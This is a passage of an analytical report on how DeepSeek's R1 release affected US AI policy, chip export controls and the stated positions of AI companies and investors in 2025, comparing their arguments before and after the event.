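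Trump announced Stargate at the White House on the 21st, but it was a private venture that its backers had been putting together for some time. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) lists SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the investment firm MGX as the initial investors, with SoftBank responsible for the finances. The companies said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. ArcaMax reported that Elon Musk publicly doubted they had the money and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Musk was wrong. Roll Call described Stargate as essentially a private development with no government input. Trump offered no money but promised to use emergency declarations so that the companies could build their own power plants.

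OpenAI and Microsoft had already used the name Stargate for a planned $100 billion supercomputer, which the press reported in March 2024, according to Semafor. At the announcement, Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said that ten buildings were already going up in Texas. According to the transcript, Trump's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, said that he had promised $100 billion in December, that Trump had asked for $200 billion, and that he had now come back with $500 billion. Son also said that the partners had signed the day before and would not have gone ahead if Trump had lost. He had good reason to flatter Trump, but partners who signed on 20 January are very unlikely to have been responding to DeepSeek's R1, which came out that day.

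Trump mentioned China twice in his remarks on the project. He called it "a competitor", said there were others, and said the money would normally have gone abroad, "in particular" to China. Trump, Altman and Ellison spent far more time on jobs, cancer and medical records. In their written statement, the companies promised to "secure American leadership in AI" and protect national security, but didn't name a rival. The race framing was already present six days before the DeepSeek shock, but it was fairly mild.

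A reporter also asked Trump whether he would rescind the order Biden had signed a week earlier to open federal land to data centres. He said no, saying it sounded like something he would like. Shivaram (2025) noted for NPR that he had found at least one last-minute Biden measure to keep. Trump cancelled Biden's main safety order but kept the one meant to help American companies build faster, until he replaced it with his own in July.

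On 23 January, Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told his science, AI and national security advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever stood in the way of that goal. He gave them 180 days to write an action plan.

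Much of the order's wording comes from the campaign. Its stated purposes include "human flourishing", a phrase from the July platform. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), presented the order as Trump "fulfilling his promise" and repeated the platform's complaint that Biden's order was dangerous and hindered innovation. The main addition is "dominance", which is absent from the platform's passage on AI. At the signing, Sacks said the policy was "to dominate and to lead the world in AI" (Axios, 2025). But Trump had already made American leadership in AI the aim of an order in 2019.

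DeepSeek does not appear in the Stargate transcript, the 23 January order or the fact sheet. China does not appear in the order or the fact sheet either. The index to Trump's remarks at the signing on the 23rd lists AI and China separately, and its entries for China cover trade, relations with Russia and China's president. An index can miss a passing comment, so it is weaker evidence than a full transcript.

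The order came three days after R1's release, so its timing rules out only the later shock as a cause. But on the evening of the 27th Trump said he had been reading about the Chinese companies that day "and over the last couple of days", which would mean he learned about DeepSeek after signing the order. His advisers may have known sooner. Sacks follows the industry closely and could have read about V3, the model DeepSeek released in December. By then, though, the promise to repeal Biden's order was a year old.

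### The official reaction to R1

The order of events can't rule out DeepSeek's influence on decisions the government made after 27 January. Comparing those decisions with earlier plans helps only partly, because an event can increase support for a plan without changing its wording.

Trump's first comments came at a dinner for House Republicans in Miami (*Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida*, 2025). He began with the revocation, which he said would let AI companies concentrate on being the best and not "the most woken". He then called the cheaper Chinese method "a positive", because American companies would use it too and save money, and added that nobody really knew if it was true. After that, he said DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call for our industries".

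The phrase sounds more alarmed in headlines than in the speech. Trump addressed the warning to companies, and his answer was to "unleash" them, which he had already promised to do. He also told the audience that he was about to sign four executive orders, none of which concerned AI. They covered a missile shield, transgender people in the military, the teaching of racial theories to troops, and service members who had lost their jobs over the COVID vaccine. When a reporter asked whether DeepSeek was a threat to national security, he answered "No" and called it "a very good development", according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech.

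In the same speech, Trump threatened tariffs on Taiwanese chips, but the transcript doesn't support reading this as a response to DeepSeek. He made the threat well before he mentioned AI, in a long passage about bringing factories home that also covered medicines, steel, cars and washing machines. Some observers still connected the tariffs to DeepSeek, probably because he spoke about both on the same evening. The law firm Mintz, in *DeepSeek’s Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump’s AI Agenda*, treated the threat as his first reaction to DeepSeek.

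Sacks went further than Trump in his post defending the revocation, saying Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same" (quoted in Quartz). The implication that China would not was doubtful because, as Meyer pointed out, China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for its own AI companies. On Fox News the next day, Sacks said the Chinese were "hot on our heels" and estimated the American lead at three to six months (Fox News, *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*).

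In another appearance, a Fox host asked Sacks about the risk from AI and played an old clip in which Musk said there was some chance that AI "will kill us all". According to MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative media-monitoring group, Sacks replied that AI was a powerful technology with military uses, so America had to win the race with China. "We have to do everything we can to win," he said, and he described the revocation as Trump's first step.

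The platform justified the revocation on grounds of innovation and free speech. A few days after the shock, Sacks described it as the first step in a contest with China. He probably believed this already, since the race argument was common among the investors around him, but he could now cite R1 when defending the decision on television. This change in the stated reason is what the amplifier explanation predicts, and it is DeepSeek's clearest effect on the government in those weeks.

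### Vance in Paris

Vice President Vance set out four priorities in his speech at the Paris summit on 11 February, according to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025). He wanted American AI to be the world's standard, governments to avoid excessive regulation, AI to be free of ideological bias, and growth to benefit workers. The first three were already in Trump's January order or the fact sheet published with it. The emphasis on workers was new but had little to do with China.

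Vance's tone was also new. Trump had cancelled a safety order without arguing against safety in general, but Vance told his audience that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (quoted in another Washington Times article, 2025). He said that building would win it, and gave power plants and chip factories as examples. He was describing safety as a weakness in a contest, which is the strongest form of the race frame. The United States also refused to sign the summit's final statement, which called for AI to be open, ethical and safe.

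Vance's main target in his speech at the Paris AI summit was Europe. *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) called the speech a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks, and the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a rejection of "European-style" regulation. Vance also warned against cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian countries, giving surveillance cameras and 5G equipment as examples. He did not name DeepSeek, but many listeners would have thought of it two weeks after the shock. He could have given nearly the same speech if R1 had never come out, though perhaps to a less anxious audience.

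### The AI Action Plan

Mintz suggested in late January that DeepSeek might push the administration to finish its AI action plan early, but the White House published the plan, "Winning the Race", on 23 July, a day after Trump's 180-day deadline. In a speech launching it, Trump said that America had started the AI race and was going to win it, according to NTD's *Trump Releases AI Action Plan, Signs 3 Executive Orders* (2025). He also said the country was "suddenly engaged in a fast-paced competition", in a passage that Sacks (2025) quoted while comparing him to John F. Kennedy declaring the space race. The word "suddenly" is surprising because Trump had talked about competing with China on a podcast a year earlier, and it may reflect DeepSeek's impact in January.

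The AI Action Plan contains more than 90 policy actions and does not mention DeepSeek by name. *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (Ghavi and Katsuki, 2025), a client summary from the law firm Paul Hastings, groups the actions under innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Most continue what Trump or Biden had already begun. Under the plan, agencies would remove regulations that hinder AI and buy only language models free of ideological bias, as follows from the January order. Data centres and power projects would get faster permits, which follows from Stargate and Biden's land order. Many of the more than 10,000 public comments the government received came from companies that had argued for such measures for years.

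A few proposals look more like responses to DeepSeek. America's AI Action Plan called for the government to encourage open-weight models, which Thierer had not been able to predict in November. It also called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party narratives, and to look for back doors in foreign AI systems that American infrastructure depended on. These would have been odd priorities if no Chinese model had become popular in America. In September the centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models.

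The case that DeepSeek caused a policy is stronger for testing Chinese models than for encouraging open ones. Andreessen and other investors close to Trump had defended open-weight models during the fight over California's safety bill in 2024, so the administration had allies who wanted this policy before R1. R1 gave them a new argument, that the world would build on Chinese open models if there were no good American ones. Without R1, the administration would probably still have supported open models, but with less urgency.

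The plan also addressed AI risk, though in a smaller role. It proposed testing whether advanced models could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It also proposed that federally funded laboratories order genetic material only from suppliers that screen their customers, and it called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems. The testing centre was Biden's AI Safety Institute under a new name. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, had told Roll Call early in the year that the administration would probably keep the institute and might rename it.

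### Did DeepSeek unsettle the hands-off approach?

In the week of the shock, some people expected DeepSeek to push the government away from deregulation. Mintz wrote that DeepSeek "calls into question" the administration's hands-off inclination, because it helped those in the White House who thought winning required rules, including tighter export controls. Some members of Congress pushed in that direction. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for stronger controls on the technology DeepSeek depended on. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban AI imports from China, AI exports to it and joint research with Chinese institutions. Jay Obernolte, another Republican, said companies needed clarity as soon as possible.

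This prediction was wrong about domestic policy. Mintz itself saw no sign that Congress would speed up AI legislation, and Congress did not pass Hawley's bill that year. The House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, though the Senate removed it from the budget bill at the last moment. In its action plan, the White House told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding it federal money. The hands-off approach was, if anything, more ambitious in July than in January.

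Export controls are a better place to look for an effect, because the government changed its mind about them several times during 2025.

| Date in 2025 | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January | Biden's Commerce Department issues its "diffusion" rule, capping chip sales to most countries | Tighter from 15 May |
| April | The government requires a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Tighter for China |
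| May | The Commerce Department drops the diffusion rule two days before companies must comply | Looser for most other countries |
| July | The government says it will grant licences for the H20 | Looser for China |
| August | Nvidia agrees to pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales | Sales allowed for a fee |
| December | Trump says Nvidia may sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese buyers, for a 25% share | Looser for China than in January |

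The April decision is the one DeepSeek is most likely to have caused. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers after earlier controls stopped it selling them the H800, the chip on which DeepSeek trained V3. The Internet Governance Project reported that soon after the shock, the House committee's leaders from both parties asked Trump's national security adviser to consider new controls on the chips DeepSeek relied on. Less than three months later, the government restricted the H20.

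Other factors also influenced these decisions. Trump had ordered a review of export controls in a trade memorandum on 20 January, when, by his own account, he had not yet heard of DeepSeek. The H20 decision came in the same weeks that he raised tariffs on Chinese goods above 100%. The government told Nvidia it was worried the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a concern that dated back to Biden's controls. At most, the evidence supports the view that DeepSeek made restricting the H20 a higher priority.

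The reversal in July is harder to explain. The government knew at least as much about DeepSeek then as it had in April, but the trade talks had changed, and officials tied the H20 to a deal over Chinese rare earth minerals. Both sides of the argument over controls could also cite R1. Supporters of tighter controls could say that American chips had helped DeepSeek and that the company itself had called access to chips its biggest bottleneck, while supporters of looser controls could say that the existing ones had failed to stop it. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's capacity to train AI by only 10% to 15% and might take another year or two to have their full effect. Mintz predicted that DeepSeek might lead Trump to "tighten, loosen, or keep in place" the controls, which covered every possible outcome.

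Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher who spoke to Meyer in the same week, made a riskier prediction. He expected the White House to keep controls on the most powerful chips and probably to like the diffusion rule, since it gave America leverage over countries that wanted more chips. The White House did keep Nvidia's newest chips out of China that year. But it abandoned the diffusion rule, and by December it was willing to sell China a much stronger chip than the H20, which Chinese companies could buy when R1 came out. This is close to the opposite of what one would expect if the shock had made Washington determined to deny China computing power.

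Officials, however, cited the race with China to defend the sales. They argued that Chinese developers who relied on American chips would be less likely to build up Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. By the end of 2025 the administration was using the race to justify both restricting and selling chips. Supporters of each policy had found arguments in DeepSeek, but it had not settled which policy would prevail.

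## What the same people argued before and after

Most of the prominent people and companies that cited DeepSeek in early 2025 were asking for things they already wanted. OpenAI, Meta, Scale AI's Alexandr Wang, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the investor Marc Andreessen had all taken their main positions and used competition with China as an argument before the DeepSeek shock. Some people changed their minds, but mainly about how far ahead the United States was and whether American companies should release open-weight models. It is much harder to find someone who switched from warning mainly about AI's dangers to talking mainly about beating China and gave DeepSeek as the reason.

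### Comparing people with their earlier selves

Suppose a company wanted Congress to override state AI laws in both December 2024 and March 2025, but cited DeepSeek only in March. The company would then have found a new argument for a position it already held. If it had instead defended the state laws in December, DeepSeek would be a plausible reason for its change of mind. Comparing the same people over time also avoids mistaking a change of officials for a change of mind, which is a risk when comparing Washington in 2024 and 2025.

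The election still complicates the comparison, because Trump took office at about the same time as the DeepSeek shock and people who lobby a government adjust to whoever runs it. A new tone could therefore be a response to DeepSeek, Trump or both. Requests that stayed the same are easier to interpret, because neither event changed them.

| Speaker | Before the shock | After the shock | What stayed the same | What changed |
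|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Economic Blueprint, 13 January 2025 | Submission to the White House, 13 March 2025 | Federal override of state rules, freedom to train on public material, faster permits | Far more about China; a call to ban Chinese AI chips |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg's open letter, July 2024 | Submission to the White House, March 2025 | No restrictions on releasing open-weight models | DeepSeek as the rival that would set the world's standard |
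| Dario Amodei | "Machines of Loving Grace", October 2024 | Essay on DeepSeek, late January 2025 | Keep advanced chips from China | Greater urgency |
| Alexandr Wang | Letter to Trump, 21 January 2025 | Testimony to the House, 9 April 2025 | More federal effort on data, regulation by use | DeepSeek by name; a single federal standard for AI |
| Marc Andreessen | "Why AI Will Save the World", June 2023 | "Sputnik moment" post, 26 January 2025 | The West must beat China | A new comparison, with no new request |

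### OpenAI in January and March

OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, *AI in America* (2025), came out a week before R1. It described AI as "a race America can and must win", estimated that $175 billion in global funds was waiting to be invested in AI projects, and warned that the money would go to projects backed by China if America failed to attract it. Its main historical lesson, though, came from Britain, where an 1865 law required someone to walk ahead of every car with a red flag and limited cars to four miles an hour. OpenAI contrasted this with the American officials who had helped their car industry grow.

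OpenAI wanted companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government on safety tests to be exempt from state rules on the same risks. It also wanted AI models to be allowed to learn from publicly available information. It proposed special zones with faster permits for power plants, a pact with allied countries on AI infrastructure, and federal commitments to buy what new AI infrastructure produced.

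All of these requests reappeared in the submission that OpenAI's head of global affairs sent to the White House for the AI Action Plan (Lehane, 2025). Lehane said the proposals came from the Blueprint, except those on copyright, which updated it. OpenAI (2025) also announced them as recommendations that "build on" the Blueprint. This is unusually direct evidence that the requests were older than the shock, because it comes from the company itself.

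The language changed much more. Mentions of "China", "Chinese", "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) and "PRC" (People's Republic of China), excluding web addresses, rose from seven in the January document to 36 in the March document. This count treats "Chinese Communist Party (CCP)" as two mentions. The March document is longer, but much less than five times as long. Mentions of DeepSeek rose from zero to eight.

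The same kind of count is less clear for safety. "Safety" appears five times in January and three times in March, but two of the January mentions are about children and one is about horse-drawn traffic. "Safeguard" and its variants fall from eleven to two, and many of the January uses were about protecting AI models from misuse. OpenAI still mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons in March, but it gave much less space to its own precautions.

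DeepSeek added competition with China to OpenAI's argument for its copyright request. In January, OpenAI had already argued that developers in other countries ignored copyright, but it didn't name China. In March, it wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". OpenAI was defending lawsuits over its training data, including one from *The New York Times*, so it had strong reasons to make this request whatever happened in China.

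Some of OpenAI's requests look like responses to DeepSeek. It wanted the government to test foreign models for back doors or "malign influence", and it proposed coordinated bans on Chinese AI chips and on Chinese models that put users' privacy at risk. In January, its only request about foreign models had been that the government share its test results with American companies. The administration's AI Action Plan later included checks for back doors, so DeepSeek may have influenced OpenAI's request and, through that request, government policy. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since DeepSeek was selling a rival to o1 for a small fraction of the price. OpenAI described DeepSeek as state-subsidised and state-controlled without giving a source for either claim.

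Trump's arrival probably explains part of the new tone. Lehane began the submission by quoting Trump's January order and Vance's Paris speech, and left out the Blueprint's proposals on child safety and labelling AI-made images. A new government that disliked AI rules gave OpenAI a reason to drop child safety, while DeepSeek gave it no obvious one. However, a paper on national strategy might have omitted the subject anyway.

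OpenAI also reissued the Blueprint in February, after the DeepSeek shock, with the label "Advancing AI Education". If DeepSeek had prompted the company to change its policy, one might have expected a different theme.

### Meta, Google and Anthropic

Seven weeks after the DeepSeek shock, the largest AI companies submitted policy requests in response to the administration's call for comments on its AI Action Plan. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* compared the submissions and found that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before it became well known. The writer disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic and that he co-hosted a podcast at *The New York Times*, so he had connections on both sides of the argument. The two OpenAI documents support his finding.

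Meta mainly asked the government not to restrict open-weight models. Zuckerberg had made this case in July 2024 in an open letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He argued that closing American models to keep them from China, as some people wanted, would fail and would mostly put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage. In March 2025, Meta told the White House that open models were "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China". It warned that export controls on them would let companies such as DeepSeek set the standard that the world builds on.

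Meta defended open models with different arguments in 2024 and 2025. In 2024, Zuckerberg mainly argued that trying to keep models from China would not work. The 2025 argument depends on China having an open model good enough for other countries to adopt, and R1 was the first that most American officials had heard of. DeepSeek therefore gave Meta a better argument, though Platformer pointed out that Meta did not mention that researchers had used its Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military.

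Google asked that developers not be held responsible when customers misuse their models. Platformer quotes no appeal to DeepSeek in support of this, which suggests that companies were asking a friendly government for what they already wanted, whether or not they could point to China. More than 400 Hollywood figures sent a submission against weakening copyright for AI companies, so talk of a race had not persuaded everyone who responded.

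Platformer also found that the companies hardly used the word "safety". It counted one use in OpenAI's submission when there are three, but that barely affects the finding. Anthropic, which had talked about AI risk more than its rivals, used the word only in the name of the government's AI Safety Institute. Platformer compared Anthropic to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter, because it presented its worries about dangerous AI as national security concerns.

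Anthropic used DeepSeek differently from Meta and OpenAI. It told the White House that R1 had answered most of its test questions about making biological weapons, even when the questions were openly malicious. It did not think R1 was dangerous enough to matter, but it wanted the government to be able to test future models quickly, whether American or foreign. A Chinese model could therefore support arguments about AI risk as well as arguments about a race with China.

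### Dario Amodei and chips

Most of Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" is about the good that powerful AI could do, for example in medicine and in poor countries. In one passage, which North (2025) reproduced in a critical commentary shortly before R1 came out, Amodei worried that some people would refuse AI's benefits as others refuse vaccines. But he also proposed an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, build AI quickly, keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries, and then offer AI's benefits to countries that joined it.

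The physicist Tegmark, who has campaigned for a pause in AI development, wrote that the entente strategy was gaining support among people who worked on AI safety as well as in national security circles. He considered it fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, and said other supporters privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China". So by the end of 2024 people who worried about AI risk were already arguing among themselves about whether to race China.

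Amodei repeated the request for tighter chip controls in an early January newspaper article with Matt Pottinger, a security official from Trump's first term. A few weeks later, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei considered whether DeepSeek had weakened the case for the controls and concluded that they were "even more existentially important than they were a week ago".

The essay is also the most careful argument from the time that R1 should have surprised nobody. Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality fell about fourfold each year. V3 came roughly a year after comparable American models, so on that trend it should have cost a third to a quarter as much to train. It was also weaker, and he put the difference in quality at another factor of two, which brings the expected cost to about an eighth. He thought V3 was at best in line with this. He said that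 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but wouldn't give the exact figure. In his view, the new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected saving.

R1 did not change his forecast either. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to need millions of chips. He argued that if China could get that many, both countries would have such systems, and China might put more of its effort into military uses. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. The efficiency gains did not weaken this argument, because he expected every company to spend the savings on training better models.

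Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek, so he had a commercial reason to want stronger export controls. He also played down the threat that DeepSeek posed to companies like his and described its staff as curious researchers who wanted to make useful technology. His request, forecast and reasons had changed little since the autumn, and DeepSeek mainly gave him an occasion to repeat them to a much larger audience. In February he talked to Schneider, host of the *ChinaTalk* podcast, about export controls and DeepSeek's willingness to provide information about biological weapons.

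### Alexandr Wang's war

Wang is a useful test because his newspaper advertisement about the "AI War" came out before the shock. In the accompanying letter, which Scale AI put on its website, Wang asked the government to spend more on AI and change how it spent the money, review the rules that affected AI workers, make every agency's data usable by AI by 2027, produce cheaper energy, and regulate AI by its use in each industry. He said leading companies spent about 60% of their AI money on computing, 30% on data and 10% on algorithms, while the government spent roughly 90% on algorithms. Scale AI sells data to AI developers, so it would have benefited if the government had copied these companies.

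Wang gave Trump's arrival as his reason for publishing his recommendations when he did. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, that the new White House wanted to move quickly and was asking the industry for advice. "They're listening," he said. He had talked to future cabinet secretaries over the weekend before the inauguration and found them all excited about AI. He wanted standards that would prevent major harms, but said that leadership, not safety, was "the number one goal", which is a clear statement of the race frame.

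Eleven weeks later Wang (2025) repeated much of this to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, again calling for the government to prepare its data for AI, regulate uses instead of the technology itself, and look for gaps in existing rules. His new proposals were a national reserve of government data, a project using AI agents in every agency within a year, and a single federal standard in place of hundreds of state bills. He said DeepSeek "may have sent shockwaves around the world" but was one of several advanced Chinese models. He also quoted Trump's remark about a wake-up call.

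The new proposals mostly extended the old ones, and Wang based them more on China's spending on data than on R1. He traced his concern to a visit to China in 2018. His essay "The AI War and How to Win It" is in the record of *Man and Machine* (2023), a House Armed Services Committee hearing on AI in warfare. He used the image of a war at least eighteen months before he put it in a newspaper advertisement. Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World" is in the same record.

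### Andreessen and the "Sputnik moment"

Andreessen began that essay by saying people were "freaking out" about AI (Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). He wanted companies to build AI without government interference and open models to spread freely, and he thought false claims about risk would help large firms win rules that protected them from competitors. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he also wanted governments and companies to work together on managing risks. He ended with China, calling for Western AI to achieve "absolute global dominance" and summarizing the aim as "We win, they lose" (Fortune, 2023).

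A month later, Andreessen said on a podcast that he could have two different conversations about AI with the "exact same person" in Washington, depending on whether China came up (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*). He said that if nobody mentioned China, the official disliked technology companies and wanted to damage them, but if somebody did, the official wanted American companies to succeed so that they could beat the Chinese.

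Andreessen was a lobbyist of sorts describing his own success, so he may have overestimated how easily the officials changed their minds. But his account is good evidence of what he believed about the argument eighteen months before the DeepSeek shock. If he was right, any event that made officials associate AI with China would have moved many conversations from the first kind to the second, without changing anyone's opinion of either subject.

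Marc Andreessen's post of 26 January 2025 comparing R1 to Sputnik had only six words and didn't call for any action. Two days earlier he had called R1 an impressive breakthrough and, because it was open source, "a profound gift to the world". Both posts fitted his 2023 essay, in which he wanted open models to spread and the US to beat China.

The investor Kai-Fu Lee had already made the Sputnik comparison about AI in *AI Superpowers* (2018). He applied it to the victories of Google's AlphaGo program over champion Go players, which he thought had shocked China into investing in AI. In 2025 Americans applied it to themselves, and within days Chuck Schumer and Rampell had taken it up. By 6 February Steven Sinofsky and Martin Casado, of Andreessen's firm, had written that "many are already referring to this as a Sputnik moment". A year later Siegler joked that the Sputnik moment had "sputtered".

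The phrase was convenient partly because it did not commit anyone to a particular policy. Andreessen had wanted the government to leave companies alone, while Schumer used the same words to call for public investment. Schumer was repeating an earlier position too, since in May 2024 he and three other senators had published a plan calling for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI outside defence.

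### Looking for converts

None of the five speakers in the table both changed sides and named DeepSeek as the reason. A chief executive and a senator come closest, but neither fits well.

Sam Altman's change of position is the most dramatic. In May 2023 he told Richard Blumenthal's Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that making companies get government approval before releasing such models would be "disastrous". The first hearing was about rules for AI, and the second was titled "Winning the AI Race". Because one came before the DeepSeek shock and the other after, someone who looked only at these two hearings might conclude that DeepSeek changed the positions of both Altman and the Senate.

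But Altman had changed his position before R1 came out. In July 2024 he wrote in *The Washington Post* that the world faced a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI, and OpenAI's Blueprint of 13 January 2025 proposed voluntary testing with no licences. Democrats ran the 2023 hearing, but by 2025 Republicans controlled the Senate and the chairman was Ted Cruz, who had opposed Biden's AI rules for years. The election and a long commercial shift at OpenAI explain most of the contrast between the two hearings.

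Altman did change his position on open models in the week of the shock. Answering questions on Reddit on 31 January, he said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on the issue and needed a different strategy, though he added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it wasn't the top priority. That August, OpenAI released its first open-weight large language models since 2019. Altman may already have been considering the change, but its subject and timing make DeepSeek a likely influence. His statement was also more concrete than anything else a leading American executive said that week.

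Senator Josh Hawley responded to DeepSeek with a bill to cut AI ties with China, but he already held his views on both China and AI regulation. He had not defended cooperation before, and he continued to worry about AI's dangers after R1. In 2023 he and Senator Richard Blumenthal had proposed licences for advanced AI, and in September 2025 they introduced a bill to make developers put their most advanced systems through government risk tests.

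This search covers people who speak in public for a living, who are the least likely to admit a change of mind. Congressional staff, civil servants and junior researchers leave fewer speeches to compare. A few of them quite possibly changed their minds without leaving a record, and those changes could have mattered, but there is little sign that many of the people who led the debate changed theirs.

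### Who revised an estimate of China's lag?

Under the information explanation, people would instead change their estimates of the American lead. Several people besides Eric Schmidt did lower theirs. Altman said in the same Reddit session that OpenAI would keep making better models but would have a smaller lead than in earlier years. Hetzner reported that Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI company Perplexity, told CNBC that people had thought the Chinese were "just good at copying", and that this was changing.

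The better-informed people revised their views before the shock. In his letter of 21 January, Wang wrote that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 but no longer were, and he mentioned "very powerful advances" in the past month. He didn't name DeepSeek, but it had released V3 in late December, and he had given his interview about the letter on the day R1 came out. Amodei thought that V3 "should have made people take notice a month ago", and said Anthropic certainly had. He put it seven to ten months behind comparable American models. Both men had therefore learned from V3 what many investors and politicians learned a month later from the fall in Nvidia's shares.

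This is fair evidence that V3 and R1 carried real information. The estimates are hard to compare, because Schmidt was judging the two countries, Amodei a single model and Altman his own company. The speakers also had reasons to pick a large or a small number, since claiming a narrow lead helps someone who wants government help and claiming a wide one helps someone reassuring investors. OpenAI's March submission to the White House contains both messages. It described R1 as "at best on par" with several American models and said that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

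The information also did little to change what people wanted done. Wang and Amodei both thought China had narrowed the gap, and both kept asking for what they had asked for before. This makes sense if they already expected a close contest, because a narrower gap would make the contest more urgent without giving them a reason to question whether it was one.

### What speakers may have believed in private

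In a later essay, Amodei wrote that it had been hard to persuade most policymakers of anything except leaving AI alone, so safety advocates, including his own company, had concentrated on modest measures such as transparency laws, export controls on chips and collecting data on jobs. He did not think these were enough. If he is right about his own side, its members had publicly asked for less than they thought necessary, which is a reason to be careful about inferring anyone's beliefs from their requests.

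Public arguments don't always reveal private concerns, so the comparison could mislead in either direction. Chip controls can serve both the risk frame and the race frame, so an advocate could keep asking for them while privately caring about something quite different. At Anthropic, for example, the risk frame survived under the language of national security. Someone else could have lost interest in safety long before January 2025 and waited until the government and the news made it easy to say so. OpenAI's requests were much the same in January and March, but its executives' worries about AI may have been weaker in January than the Blueprint's many safeguards suggested, or stronger in March than the company's eight mentions of DeepSeek suggested.

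## Counts of news coverage and social media posts

DeepSeek attracted enormous attention in the last week of January 2025, and on the social network Bluesky most of it had gone by March. Counts of articles and posts are much weaker evidence of whether people began to describe AI as a race. No published data track the daily share of AI coverage, or of speeches in Congress, that described AI as a race that January. The closest available data are monthly, and they show no lasting rise in talk of competition after the DeepSeek shock.

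### How much people talked, and in what terms

The number of articles or posts about AI can rise while the share that uses a particular frame falls. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), a study of online creative communities, found that monthly posts in the category "community engagement" rose from 19 to 106 between April and October 2022, but their share of all AI posts fell from 26.4% to 6.4%. New image generators had prompted many more posts about how to use the tools.

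The same could have happened in January 2025. Suppose 2 of a newspaper's 20 AI stories in early January were about the AI race, and 6 of its 100 AI stories were in the week of the shock. The number of race stories would have tripled, but their share of the paper's AI coverage would have fallen from 10% to 6%.

The amount of coverage DeepSeek received is therefore weak evidence of how the media framed it. On 30 January, Parkin (2025) described in *Media Insights* a "media frenzy" that had drawn the world's attention, but an article praising R1's low price added to that frenzy as much as one calling R1 a Sputnik moment.

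Other writers described the frame without counting articles or posts. CJR, a magazine about journalism, wrote that much of the coverage presented the story "through a geopolitical lens". Monash Lens' *DeepSeek's AI* connected the reaction to years of talk about an "AI arms race". Both are probably right about the DeepSeek stories. But a story about a Chinese rival to ChatGPT is likely to mention China, so these descriptions are weak evidence that journalists had changed how they wrote about AI in general.

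### How long the attention lasted

The best evidence on how long attention to DeepSeek lasted comes from Bluesky, which works much like X. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) studied 17 communities, found through "starter packs", lists of recommended accounts that users share with newcomers. Six communities had to do with AI, including researchers, artists who reject AI, and activists for and against it. The other eleven were academic fields from computer science to marine biology. The communities ranged from 277 to 3,535 accounts. The paper counted how many of their posts mentioned DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok each week from January 2025 to August 2026.

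DeepSeek had the tallest peak of the five, higher than ChatGPT's when OpenAI released GPT-5. It then fell to a low, flat level and had no comparable revival over the next eighteen months. ChatGPT and Claude had long periods of steady discussion between their peaks.

For January and February 2025, the researchers also tracked posts hour by hour. Activity rose slightly soon after R1's release on 20 January, but only in the groups closest to AI (AI researchers, people with a general interest in AI, computer scientists and engineers). Activity in the other groups stayed mostly flat until 27 January. In almost every group with enough data, activity peaked 1.3 to 1.6 days after the start of 27 January. Posting itself probably peaked slightly earlier, because the researchers treated an account as active for 24 hours after each post.

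These timings fit part of the information explanation, which predicts that well-informed people will react before others. But even the AI researchers were most active after the shares fell, so a large part of their discussion was also a response to the commotion.

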